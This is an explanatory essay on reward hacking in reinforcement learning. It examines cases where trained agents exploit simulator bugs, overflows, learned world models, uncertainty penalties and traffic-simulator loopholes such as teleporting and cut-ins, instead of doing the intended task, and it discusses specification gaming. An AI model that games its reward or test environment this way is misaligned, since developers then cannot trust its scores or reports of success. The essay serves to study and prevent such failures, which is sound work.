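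The most drastic case is a controller for stopping aircraft. In the system that Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, describes, an incoming plane hooks a cable, and a computer sets the brake pressure on two drums of tape attached to the cable. (Lehman and colleagues place it on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's own papers place it on a runway.) Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, lists what the score penalized:

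- stopping beyond 335 metres
- a force above 360 kilonewtons in the cable or tape
- a deceleration above 2.8 g for the pilot
- a force on the hook above what the aircraft's structure can bear

Any airfield would want roughly the same things.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These controllers applied a braking force that would have wrecked a real aircraft, but the number was too large for the computer to store and overflowed to zero. The simulator then registered no strain on the plane, the cable or the pilot. A plane with no force on it would not stop, so presumably the overflow happened only at certain moments or affected only the figure used for scoring.

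Feldt warned in 1998 that the program used to evaluate the controllers must be free of errors because it is a "single point of failure". He also ran 80 evolved controllers through 10,000 test cases each. Such tests can reveal that a controller handles light planes well and heavy ones badly, but they cannot reveal an error in the simulator itself.

A simulator can also mislead without having a bug. Feldt's simulator left out the inertia of the hydraulics and the stretch of the tape. The controllers set a new pressure every 10 metres, which is ten times a second for a plane travelling at 100 m/s. A controller that relied on the pressure changing instantly could score well in the simulator but work badly on a real runway.

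Some bugs in this literature are not simulator artifacts. Lehman and colleagues describe an agent that found an unknown bug in the Atari game Q\*bert and raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game does not simulate another environment in which the exploit could fail. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, from Interconnects, makes a similar distinction between robots, whose worst exploits tend to fail outside the simulator, and software agents, for which the simulation and reality can be the same.

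### Fireballs that never form

People wrote the code in all of these cases, so someone could find the faulty line and repair it, but a learned world model has no such line. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained one to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room and the player can only move sideways to dodge them. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the game counts as solved when the average is above 750.

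In "World Models" (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die, based on the player's action and the network's memory of earlier frames. They then trained a small controller using only these predictions.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in particular ways. A player's movements have neither effect in Doom itself. The prediction network had learned which frames tend to follow which, but not that a fireball persists until it hits something, and certain unusual movements led it to predict frames without fireballs. The controller also received the network's internal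 memory as an input, which made these movements easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the memory of the game engine.

Their remedy was to make the imitation less predictable. The network assigns probabilities to several possible continuations, such as a monster firing or not firing. A setting called the temperature controls how often the simulation follows the less likely ones.

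| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random scores 210 in the real game. The controller trained at a temperature of 0.10 scored lower than that, although it was nearly perfect in the model. At that temperature, the model never produced a continuation in which a monster fires, whatever the controller did. The controller therefore faced no danger in training and did not have to exploit anything to score well.

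The experiments in the table changed only the simulator, whereas those on the traffic merge kept the simulator and changed the reward. The score in the real game still rose more than fivefold, which is hard to attribute to the reward. However, the scores varied a lot (the standard deviation at a temperature of 1.15 was 556), and picking the best temperature required results from the real game. Someone training a robot may not have equivalent real-world results.

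### A recording without a fall

In November 2026, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) presented a much more detailed case. It examined the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Its network predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and joint commands. Each state consists of 45 numbers for the motion and tilt of the body and the angle, speed and torque of 12 joints. Each prediction then becomes part of the next input. Policies train for 100 steps at a time, or two seconds of motion, on 4,096 robots simulated by the network.

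The developers had released a trained network and one recording. The recording has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, and the robot never falls.

Singh rebuilt the network, trained new versions of it on this recording, and trained policies inside three of those versions. To test the policies, Singh built a separate model of the robot in MuJoCo. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this model, so the MuJoCo robot was at least capable of walking.

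The three new policies fell in all 80 episodes. Inside the learned simulators, each had fallen in at most one of 512 imagined episodes, and their imagined returns were between 3.79 and 5.13. A policy that Singh trained in the developers' released network had an imagined return of only 2.07, but it fell in 10 percent of its MuJoCo episodes.

The part of the simulator that predicts when an episode ends had no examples of falls to learn from. Even when Singh gave the three simulators the true history leading up to a fall less than 0.2 seconds away, they predicted the fall in at most 12 percent of cases. A policy could therefore keep collecting reward for walking while staggering in ways that would make any real robot fall.

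Failing to predict falls cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the released network also predicted none of the eight such falls by the policy trained in it. Its developers had trained it on different data, probably far more of it. Singh's comparison also changed the reward, which included a penalty for uncertain predictions in the released network but not in the three rebuilt simulators.

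More data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million steps of MuJoCo motion, some of it noisy or random, and trained new simulators on them. The best new simulator predicted unseen MuJoCo motion more accurately than the released network did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. Yet the developers' policy fell in 39 percent of episodes in that simulator and in none in the released network. Policies that Singh trained in simulators of this kind did not walk. This is weaker evidence than it seems because Singh later found two design mistakes: poorly chosen scales for the state variables and far too little training.

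Singh then made 18 copies of the released network, which did produce walking policies, and trained each slightly further on MuJoCo data, for between 5 and 320 steps. All 18 predicted MuJoCo motion better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 extra steps were enough to cause this failure. If Singh had chosen the three simulators with the lowest one-step or eight-step error, all three would have produced policies that failed to walk.

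Only two of these copies had a lower error than the original at 100 steps, the length of the runs on which the policies train. The others were better only over shorter runs. The rank correlation between the 100-step error and how well the policies walked was 0.16, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.65, so the audit does not establish that engineers should check that error instead of the short-run error.

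Ranking the copies by how well the developers' policy walked in each one worked much better, with a correlation of about 0.8. But this score may only measure how far a copy had moved from the original network. It also requires a policy that already works, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

The audit covers one robot with one gait, and Singh used no hardware. The policies that "fell in physics" fell in a second simulator, and the main evidence that this simulator is reliable is that one trusted policy can walk in it. Singh trained on a 2017 laptop and stopped training each policy early, so even policies from the released network fell often. All 18 copies derive from that network. The audit is convincing evidence that a learned simulator can predict recorded motion well and still be useless for training, but it provides little evidence of how common this is.

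### Why policies leave the data

Singh found that the states and commands of the three failed policies were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy. Those of the policy trained in the released network were 1.9 times further.

Training pushes policies in this direction. Suppose the imagined robot leans 20 degrees to one side. The recording contains no such lean, so the network has not been trained to predict what happens next. In every recorded example, an upright robot is still upright a moment later, and the network may well predict that the leaning robot will stay up too. If leaning also lets the imagined robot follow its speed command more closely, the training algorithm makes leaning more likely. A real robot would fall over and its return would drop, but imagined training includes no real outcomes that could correct the prediction, so the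 next policy leans further.

The network's errors are small near its training data, where a policy has little to gain from them, but can be large further away. Ha and Schmidhuber gave the same explanation for the fireball errors in their model. They had trained it on recordings of random play, and a trained controller moves differently, so it can reach situations the recordings don't cover.

How fast errors build up over an imagined run depends on how the network was trained. Singh compared two training methods. One always gave the network the true previous state, and the other made it continue from its own predictions for eight steps. The first method produced about 10 percent less error than the second one step ahead, but five times as much after 368 steps. Training a network with only true states as input doesn't teach it to recover from its own errors.

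### Penalties for uncertainty

If policies get into trouble where the simulator is guessing, one can charge them for going there. The usual method is to make several predictions of the next state and see how much they disagree. Where there was plenty of data, the predictions should agree, and elsewhere they should scatter. The policy then trains on

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $u$ is the disagreement and $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer chooses. The follow-up version of the Robotic World Model does this with five predictions.

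Singh found that disagreement among the five predictors indicated which errors were larger but understated their size. In the released network at 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.90, but only 4.6 percent of outcomes lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, when about 68 percent should have. One reason is that the predictors share 89 percent of their parameters and a common memory, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Another is that the simulator averages the five predictions after every step and feeds the average back to all of them, which prevents their disagreements from accumulating as the errors do.

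The disagreement was too small by a factor of 6.6 at one step and 31 at 100 steps. A larger $\lambda$ would fix this only if the factor were constant. Because it isn't, any single value of $\lambda$ is too low late in a run or too high at the beginning.

In the simulators that Singh trained from scratch, the penalty caused a new failure. The predictors in these simulators disagreed by 1.08 to 2.04 on average while running the developers' walking policy, compared with 0.46 in the released network. With the same $\lambda$, the penalty was therefore two to four times as large. If a step of walking earns 1 point and the penalty subtracts half a point, tripling the disagreement raises the penalty to 1.5 points. Each step then loses half a point, and the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible. In the simulator trained on 6 million steps, the imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps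 to 1 as training went on.

The reward is at fault here, for the same reason as with the car that got a higher total reward by crashing than by waiting behind an obstacle. The designers had added a term to protect the policy from a bad simulator, and the policy optimized that term instead of walking. In another of Singh's simulators, rebuilt from the recording with five predictors and the penalty, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

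### Does a better simulator only move the loophole?

People who blame the reward can object that no simulator is perfect and that fixing one flaw only leads the policy to exploit another. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) agree, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, that any optimization method will automatically exploit the imperfections of a physics simulation, which makes results in simulation systematically too optimistic.

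One of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes illustrates the objection. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out. They patched the model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

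But rewards also need repeated patching, so if an endless series of patches counts against blaming the simulator, it counts equally against blaming the reward. Peter Krčah tried to evolve jumping in virtual creatures by scoring them on the greatest height their center of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height of the block that had started lowest. The new winners were long poles with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their foot into the air.

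The series of exploits and repairs often does end. After Sims repaired his simulator, his creatures evolved to move in ways that obeyed the laws of physics. In the video game NERO, robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls, and after the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls. The exploits can end even if the simulator still has errors, as long as exploiting those errors earns less reward than the intended behavior or training is very unlikely to find them.

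Engineers can also make errors harder to exploit without finding them first. Muratore and colleagues vary the simulator's masses, friction and other physical parameters during training, a technique called domain randomization. A trick that works only at one exact value of friction then fails in most runs and earns little reward. The policies they trained this way to balance a ball on a plate or a pole on a cart worked on real devices without further training. Ha and Schmidhuber's higher temperature works on a similar principle.

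Randomization helps only with errors that differ from one version of the simulator to the next. Hide-and-seek agents could have trained with a thousand friction values and still learned to surf, because in every version they could have pushed themselves forward without touching the ground.

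## The view that the simulator is at fault: driving and traffic simulators

A learned driver (the car that the policy controls) mostly reacts to other drivers, so the most important errors in a traffic simulator are usually in how it models human behavior. Simulated drivers who react faster or are more accommodating than real ones make the learned driver's task easier, much as being able to push without touching the ground helped the hide-and-seek agents. Documented exploits are rarer in driving than in robotics. Researchers have measured a few effects of unrealistic simulated drivers, but others are only plausible consequences of the simulators' published rules.

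### Drivers who always brake in time

SUMO's default driver never chooses a speed from which it could not stop in time. As Erdmann and Wagner explain in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model* (2025), the follower keeps its speed $v$ low enough that

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + v\tau \le \frac{V^2}{2b} + g$$

where $V$ is the leader's speed, $g$ is the gap, $b$ is the braking rate of both cars and $\tau$ is a time margin. The left side is the distance the follower needs to stop if it starts braking after $\tau$ seconds. The right side is the distance it has if the leader brakes to a halt.

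Cars that obey this rule do not run into each other if they start from a safe state. A lane change can create an unsafe state by putting a car closer to its follower than the follower would have driven. SUMO's earliest version avoided such problems by letting the follower brake as hard as it needed to, but later versions have a hard limit on emergency braking. Most of SUMO's other car-following models use the same safety mechanism, so choosing a different driver model does not necessarily remove it.

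Erdmann and Wagner, who work at the centre that develops SUMO, call this freedom from crashes a "show-stopper" for modelling traffic safety. A learned driver can exploit it by squeezing into a small gap and relying on the car behind to prevent the collision.

### A cut-in at five metres

Suppose the learner, at 20 m/s (72 km/h), moves into the next lane 5 metres ahead of a car doing 25 m/s (90 km/h) and then holds its speed. The follower closes in at 5 m/s. If it starts to brake after $d$ seconds at a rate of $b$, the distance it closes before the speeds match is

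$$5d + \frac{5^2}{2b}$$

SUMO's follower would brake very hard. Its safety rule sets aside a minimum gap of 2.5 metres, which leaves $g = 2.5$. With $b = 4.5$ m/s² and $\tau = 1$ s, the highest safe speed is about 16.5 m/s. Slowing to that speed within a step of 0.1 seconds would take a deceleration of about 85 m/s², more than eight times the acceleration of gravity. The earliest version of SUMO would have permitted this, but the current version limits the car to its emergency deceleration of 9 m/s², which is enough to avoid a collision.

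| Follower's response | Distance closed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 9 m/s² at once | 1.4 m | 3.6 m left |
| Brakes at 9 m/s² after 0.1 s | 1.9 m | 3.1 m left |
| Brakes at 4.5 m/s² at once | 2.8 m | 2.2 m left |
| Starts to brake after 1 s | 5.0 m before braking begins | Collision at a speed difference of 5 m/s |

If the reward counts only the learner's own progress and its collisions, the cut-in is not penalized in the first two rows. In the third row the cars do not touch, but SUMO would still record a collision because, according to its *Safety* page, it counts any gap smaller than the minimum gap as a collision by default. In the last row the gap closes completely before the follower's brakes take effect.

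With its default settings, SUMO would block this lane change. According to SUMO's *Change Vehicle State* page, a lane change ordered by an outside program must by default leave other cars enough distance to brake. But researchers who want the learner to make its own mistakes turn that check off, which makes the cut-in possible.

Giving the follower a realistic reaction time is also difficult. SUMO has a setting that makes drivers decide only once a second, but the German Aerospace Center cautions that this is not a true reaction time, because when drivers do decide, they respond to the situation one simulation step earlier. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the follower's delay could be anything from 0.1 to 1 second, depending on when its next decision falls. The cars touch only if the delay is at least 0.8 seconds, which happens in about three cut-ins out of ten. A policy that could observe the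 follower's acceleration over time might even learn when the next decision is due and cut in just before it. This is speculation, but it would be as clear an exploit of the simulator as those in the robotics literature.

### Cars that ignore the learner

One remedy is to make all other cars ignore the learner. Kurzer, Schörner and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation*, did this when they trained policies in SUMO to handle intersections without traffic lights. Their reason was that a policy might otherwise "exploit the fact that other agents brake for it". They present this as a precaution and do not describe a policy that had exploited other cars' braking.

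With this design, the policy has to find a large enough gap without help. Kurzer and colleagues had to make such gaps more common, so after 30 seconds they halved the probability that a new car enters each lane, from 10 to 5 percent per second.

The design replaces one false belief about drivers with the opposite one. Real drivers do ease off for a merging car, and a policy that has never met such a driver will wait for gaps it does not need. Kurzer and colleagues' policy can accelerate at 3 m/s², and the speed limit is 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. Suppose it joins a stream of traffic from a standstill. If the car behind keeps its speed, the learner needs a gap behind it of at least

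$$\frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 32 \text{ metres}$$

If the driver behind slows gently, at 1.5 m/s², the difference between the two speeds shrinks at 4.5 m/s² and the gap need only be about 21 metres. If the cars in the stream are 28 metres apart, or about two seconds, the learner's car takes up 5 metres of that and leaves at most 23. A policy that assumes no one will slow down will wait at the junction for as long as the stream lasts, while one that assumes gentle braking can go, with at most about 2 metres to spare.

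The false belief could also do harm after the merge. If the learner slows down in front of a car that ignores it, that car will hit it, so a policy might learn that braking in front of another car nearly always causes a crash. On a real road, failing to brake is usually more dangerous than braking.

SUMO allows a compromise, at least at junctions, where users can set the probability that a driver ignores approaching vehicles. A policy could then train among drivers who yield nine times out of ten. How much risk the policy takes depends on the penalty for a collision, so the designer also needs a sound reward function.

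### Charging the learner for other people's braking

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) kept drivers who react and changed the reward instead. Their policy turns at an intersection without signs, among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. They noted that an earlier policy, trained for efficiency, might disrupt other traffic. Their own policy earned 1 point for getting through and lost 0.1 for every 0.2-second step in which another car was braking. A separate safety filter predicted where the other cars would go and blocked dangerous actions.

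Over 1,000 test runs, this policy caused less braking than one that Isele and colleagues trained to keep as far as possible from other cars. It did so by entering near the front of a gap, which leaves plenty of room for the car behind but puts the learner close to the car ahead. The penalty therefore worked, but it moved some of the risk to the space between the learner and the car ahead, which the reward did not cover.

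Another weakness of counting braking time is that it can penalize a dangerous maneuver less than a mild one. In the cut-in example, the follower brakes at 9 m/s² for just over half a second, or three steps, and the learner loses 0.3 points. If the follower had lost the same 5 m/s at a gentle 1 m/s², it would have braked for 25 steps and the learner would have lost 2.5 points. The safety filter would probably have blocked the dangerous cut-in, however.

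Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, used a penalty proportional to how hard the follower brakes. Harder braking is penalized more per step but ends sooner, so the total penalty depends only on how much speed the follower loses. With their weights, losing 5 m/s subtracts about 0.17 points, while a successful merge earns 1 point. A penalty on the square of the braking rate would be nine times as large for the emergency stop as for the gentle one.

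### When the simulator drives for the learner

SUMO also protects the learner by default, because it prevents an externally controlled car from exceeding the speed that its car-following model calculates to be safe. A policy that commands full acceleration behind a slow truck will instead follow the truck at a safe distance. The policy never experiences the collision its command would have caused, and its good safety record is partly due to the simulator.

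A single number, the speed mode, controls these checks. The default, 31, turns on five of them, and 30 turns off only the safe-speed check. Setting it to 0 also removes the limits on acceleration and braking and lets the car ignore red lights. A researcher who picks 0 to leave collision avoidance to the learner may therefore also let the car stop from any speed in one step.

In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) trained and tested a freeway policy with SUMO's safety mechanisms off for the learner and on for the other vehicles. They still used a simple filter to block lane changes that would have caused an immediate collision. They ran 100 one-minute tests in each of four conditions, which differed in the speed of the slow traffic and in how imperfectly the other drivers drove.

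The policy collided in 2 to 4 percent of the runs, with 11 collisions in 400 runs altogether, or roughly one every 45 kilometres, even though the other cars were still braking for it. SUMO's own driver, with its checks on, had no collisions in the same conditions. The experiment shows how a learned driver performs without the protection that other policies in SUMO may be getting by default. It does not show that a policy comes to depend on the checks, because this one had also trained without them.

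Makantasis and colleagues then added two rules of their own. The learner had to brake if it came too close to the car ahead, and it could not change lanes in front of a faster car. The second rule, which they call very conservative, does not rely on any help from the car behind and would forbid the five-metre cut-in. With both rules in place, there were no collisions in another 400 runs. The average speed fell by less than 1 percent, so the policy had gained little speed by taking risks in front of and behind other cars.

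### Lane changes that take no time

Vehicles in SUMO change lanes instantly by default, but users can replace this behavior. SUMO's *SublaneModel* page describes two optional models that make lane changes gradual. One divides lanes into narrow strips, and the other, simpler model spreads the change over a set number of seconds.

Tires rule out an instant change. To move 3.2 metres sideways (SUMO's default lane width) in $T$ seconds, with no sideways speed at the start or the end, a car needs a sideways acceleration of at least

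$$\frac{4 \times 3.2}{T^2}$$

For a step of 0.1 seconds, this acceleration is 1,280 m/s². Tires on a dry road can provide about 8 m/s², so even a violent lane change takes around 1.3 seconds, and an ordinary one takes several. During that time, the car blocks parts of two lanes while traffic approaches from behind. A learner that can change lanes in one step avoids this and can use gaps that would close before a real car finished moving over.

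Lin and colleagues' freeway policy could change lanes instantly. It lost points for each change, and more if the car ahead was close, but it could not collide halfway through one. They do not report how it would have performed with gradual changes, so nobody can tell how much of its success came from changing lanes instantly.

Rezaee, Yadmellat and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid the problem in *Multi-lane Cruising Using Hierarchical Planning and Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy in SUMO with gradual lane changes turned on, then moved it without retraining to Webots, which models a car's motion much more realistically, while SUMO continued to run the other traffic. The policy still worked. One lane change at 50 km/h would have taken about 8 seconds without a temporary cancellation partway through, which is long enough for a car closing in at 5 m/s to gain 40 metres.

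The policy probably transferred because it had little chance to exploit the missing physics. It chose a target speed and a strip of road, and a conventional controller did the steering. But Rezaee and colleagues give example maneuvers from the Webots tests and no collision rate, so the tests show that the policy can drive a more realistic car but not how often it fails.

Rezaee and colleagues' results also suggest that SUMO is less safe than its reputation implies. The learned driver averaged 2.1 collisions per 1,000 steps and SUMO's own driver averaged 1.6, which they attribute partly to the other cars. Simulators that run a physics engine for the cars, such as CARLA, leave less room to exploit unrealistic tire behavior, but the scripted drivers around the learner can still accommodate it too readily.

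### Vehicles that disappear

Large traffic simulations sometimes jam in ways that real traffic would sort out, so SUMO moves stuck vehicles ahead, which its documentation calls teleporting. If the first car at an intersection has hardly moved for 300 seconds, the program takes it off the road and puts it back further along its route when there is room.

By default, the simulator responds to a collision by immediately teleporting the rear car to the next section of its route. A learner that hits the car ahead would therefore end up past it. If the reward counts progress and the designer has forgotten a collision penalty or set it too low, the learner can gain reward faster by crashing.

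Discounting reduces the benefit of long waits. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one decision a second, a reward that comes after a 300-second wait counts for 5 percent of its face value. Even so, if a junction is difficult enough for a policy to cross, the policy might do best by waiting to be teleported across it. Teleporting could also hide some of the delay the learner causes other drivers. A vehicle stuck behind the learner may be teleported off the road after five minutes, and one of SUMO's standard records of vehicle movements leaves out vehicles while they are teleporting. An average speed computed from that record would omit the vehicles with the worst delays.

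SUMO checks for collisions within an intersection only if the user turns on an option, and at one type of junction it never registers them. A policy could therefore drive through other vehicles at a junction without any collision being recorded. Hitting a pedestrian produces only a warning by default.

No policy in these studies is known to have used any of these tricks, and designers can easily prevent most of them. Rezaee and colleagues, for example, end the run at a collision, so the learner never benefits from being moved. The risk is greater for researchers who adopt a ready-made traffic model and its usual tolerances. In *Teleporting Vehicle* (2021), a thread on SUMO's user mailing list, one reply suggests a rule of thumb that teleports are acceptable in large simulations if they affect less than 0.1 percent of traffic, though its writer knows of no studies behind such a limit. Teleports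 at that rate hardly affect congestion estimates, but a training algorithm can often still find them.

### Recorded traffic

Some simulators replay the recorded movements of real drivers instead of inventing drivers. In nuPlan and Waymax, for example, other road users can follow the exact paths that sensors recorded on real streets. Their behavior is realistic until the learner does something that the driver it replaces did not do.

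A recorded car cannot brake for the learner, so replay shares the drawback of Kurzer and colleagues' design. The recorded drivers did react, but to the driver whose place the learner has taken. Suppose the recorded follower slowed down to let the original car merge. The gap will open in every replay, even if the learner has not signaled or moved over, and a policy can learn to count on it. If the learner arrives two seconds late, the gap may have closed, and the recorded car will drive straight through the learner's car, so replay can produce collisions that a real driver would have prevented. Both simulators can replace the recordings with cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, but this brings back the problem of a follower that always brakes in time.

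Makantasis and colleagues tested a simpler kind of unresponsive traffic, in which every other car kept its lane and a constant speed. They trained their policy with one car entering the road every two seconds. In 100 runs at that density it had no collisions, and at twice the density it had two, so a policy can evidently learn to avoid cars that do nothing to avoid it. At the training density, their policy drove at its desired speed 62 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for an optimal plan computed with full knowledge of the other cars' motion. The plan faced the same unresponsive traffic, so the difference reflects imperfect learning rather than the other cars' failure to make room.

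The policy had little margin for error, however. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, a shorter report on the same project, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) added errors of up to 10 percent to the measured positions of other cars. The policy then had one collision in 100 runs at the traffic density used in training and four at twice that density.

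### Fixed, randomized and higher-fidelity traffic

Lin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that policies depend on the simulated drivers. They trained policies to merge from a ramp and to drive on a two-lane freeway, in three kinds of traffic. In the first, every SUMO driver had the same parameters. In the second, each new car drew its parameters at random from a bell-shaped distribution, such as a time gap between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds and a desired speed between 7.33 and 9.33 m/s. The third came from LimSim, a simulator that plans a path for each car within 50 metres of the learner and that Lin and colleagues call high-fidelity. They tested every policy in all three kinds of traffic, with 1,000 runs for each combination. The table gives the percentage of runs without a collision.

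| Task and test traffic | Trained in fixed traffic | Trained in LimSim | Trained in randomized traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, fixed | 98.5 | 76.4 | 91.6 |
| Merge, LimSim | 95.2 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| Merge, randomized | 56.0 | 66.7 | 99.3 |
| Freeway, fixed | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Freeway, LimSim | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Freeway, randomized | 80.4 | 89.0 | 99.4 |

Collisions by the merging policy trained in fixed traffic rose from 15 in 1,000 runs to 440 when the drivers began to differ from one another. Both tests used the same reward, which already penalized making the follower brake. Only the transition function changed, and the change was fairly modest.

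Lin and colleagues also trained policies with all parameters randomized except one. Keeping the braking limits fixed reduced the success rate in randomized traffic from 99.3 to 94.2 percent, keeping the time gap fixed reduced it to 92.5 percent, and keeping the desired speed fixed reduced it to 65.0 percent. So the policy seems to have relied mainly on all cars having the same desired speed, and much less on their braking limits.

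A likely reason is that gaps between cars stay the same size when the cars all drive at the same speed. The policy takes control of the learner 100 metres before the merge, which is about 12 seconds away at 8.33 m/s. In fixed traffic, the policy can pick a gap at the start and aim for it. If one of the cars is 1 m/s faster or slower, that gap grows or shrinks by 12 metres before the learner arrives. Uniform speeds therefore make the simulated merge easier than a real one, so the simulator is inaccurate in a way that helps the policy. This could also be called ordinary overfitting, since the policy need not have found any strange trick.

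Training in more realistic traffic did not by itself prevent collisions. The merging policy trained in LimSim collided in almost a quarter of its runs in SUMO's fixed traffic and in a third of its runs in randomized traffic. LimSim's traffic is also simulated, not recorded from real drivers, and the simulator chooses each car's path partly by how well the path avoids collisions. Good results in LimSim are therefore weaker evidence about real roads than the term "high-fidelity" suggests.

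At the original traffic density, the policies trained in fixed traffic did fairly well in LimSim. They fell behind those trained in randomized traffic when Lin and colleagues added cars. On the freeway, raising the rate of new cars from 0.14 to 0.20 per second cut the success rate of the policy trained in fixed traffic from 98.9 to 66.5 percent. The policy trained in randomized traffic stayed at 99.9 percent, although it had trained at the same low density.

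Randomization also had drawbacks. In SUMO's fixed traffic, the randomized merging policy had more collisions than the policy trained there. In LimSim it had fewer, but its average reward was lower, so it presumably merged less smoothly or left less even gaps. The freeway traffic may also have been more aggressive than Lin and colleagues intended. According to SUMO's documentation, drivers divide the safe gap by one of the lane-changing parameters, so higher values make them more aggressive, but the paper describes lower values that way. Its range of 1 to 5 would then include drivers who cut in with a fifth of the safe gap.

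The randomized parameters did not include reaction time. If SUMO's drivers responded at every 0.1-second step, as they do by default, the five-metre cut-in would have succeeded throughout training. Even a follower with the weakest brakes in the range, at 3.5 m/s², would have closed only 4.1 of the 5 metres.

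## The view that the two faults are one

Some researchers see little point in asking whether the reward or the simulator was at fault. A designer must turn an intended task into a program, and both the reward function and the simulated world are part of that program. On this view, an unwanted policy shows that the program differs from what the designer meant, and it hardly matters which part contains the difference.

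### Specification gaming

The best-known version of this view is in DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which defines the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead.

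That is an ordinary bad reward, but Krakovna and colleagues also count the choice of training environment as part of the specification. They therefore include the case of a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In their view, the designer misspecified this task by making false assumptions about the simulator's physics. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly counts bugs in training environments among "subtle misspecifications".

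Krakovna and colleagues argue that the problem underlying simulator bugs is "a failure of abstraction", meaning that the designer overlooked a detail the agent could exploit. They use this to answer the objection that the real world has no simulator bugs, since designers overlook details of the real world too. For example, a system that optimizes real traffic might find a security hole in the routing software that nobody had thought about.

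An experiment with real hardware supports this view. Dharna and colleagues retell how Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second. One circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. No simulator was involved, yet the failure looks much like the ones in physics engines. The same kind of mistake can therefore happen in reality, although any particular simulator exploit might not work there. The sliding robot, for example, might well get stuck on a real floor.

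The concept is also very broad. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced Krakovna's list of cases, calls it "a somewhat vague category" and attributes the behavior to a poorly specified objective. If the environment counts as part of the specification, nearly any unwanted result of successful training is a specification failure, so the label is of little help in identifying what went wrong.

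### The same reward in a different world

A better argument for treating the faults as one is that nobody can judge a reward function without knowing the environment it is used in. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the game's score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles hitting them and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players. This is a standard example of a bad reward, but Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have circled forever on a track without the lagoon.

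Sometimes a failure can be blamed on three things. An agent playing Pokémon Red earned a reward for every screen that looked new, to encourage it to explore. Instead, it stayed in the first town watching animated water and flowers. Dharna and colleagues trace this to the novelty reward, the animations and the agent's raw-pixel observations. The developer fixed the problem by raising the threshold for novelty.

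*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this dependence. The method treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer tests a robot on maps with grass and dirt, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. A later map contains lava. A robot that takes the reward literally drives through it. A robot using the method reasons that a reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behavior on the original maps. It therefore doesn't take the missing penalty as evidence that lava is acceptable, and it goes around.

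One could say that the reward lacked a term for lava or that the training map lacked lava. Both are true, and the designer would probably have added the term if the map had included lava.

### Two cases on the boundary

Dharna and colleagues sort their cases of reward hacking into flawed rewards and insufficiently constrained environments, depending on whether researchers usually fix the problem by revising the reward or the environment. They call the boundary between the two classes "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environmental constraints "jointly specify a task", and two of their cases fall on that boundary.

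One case comes from a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of an army. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose in the first experiments, and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in scripted AI, which was fairly competent, then took back control and fought the battles for them.

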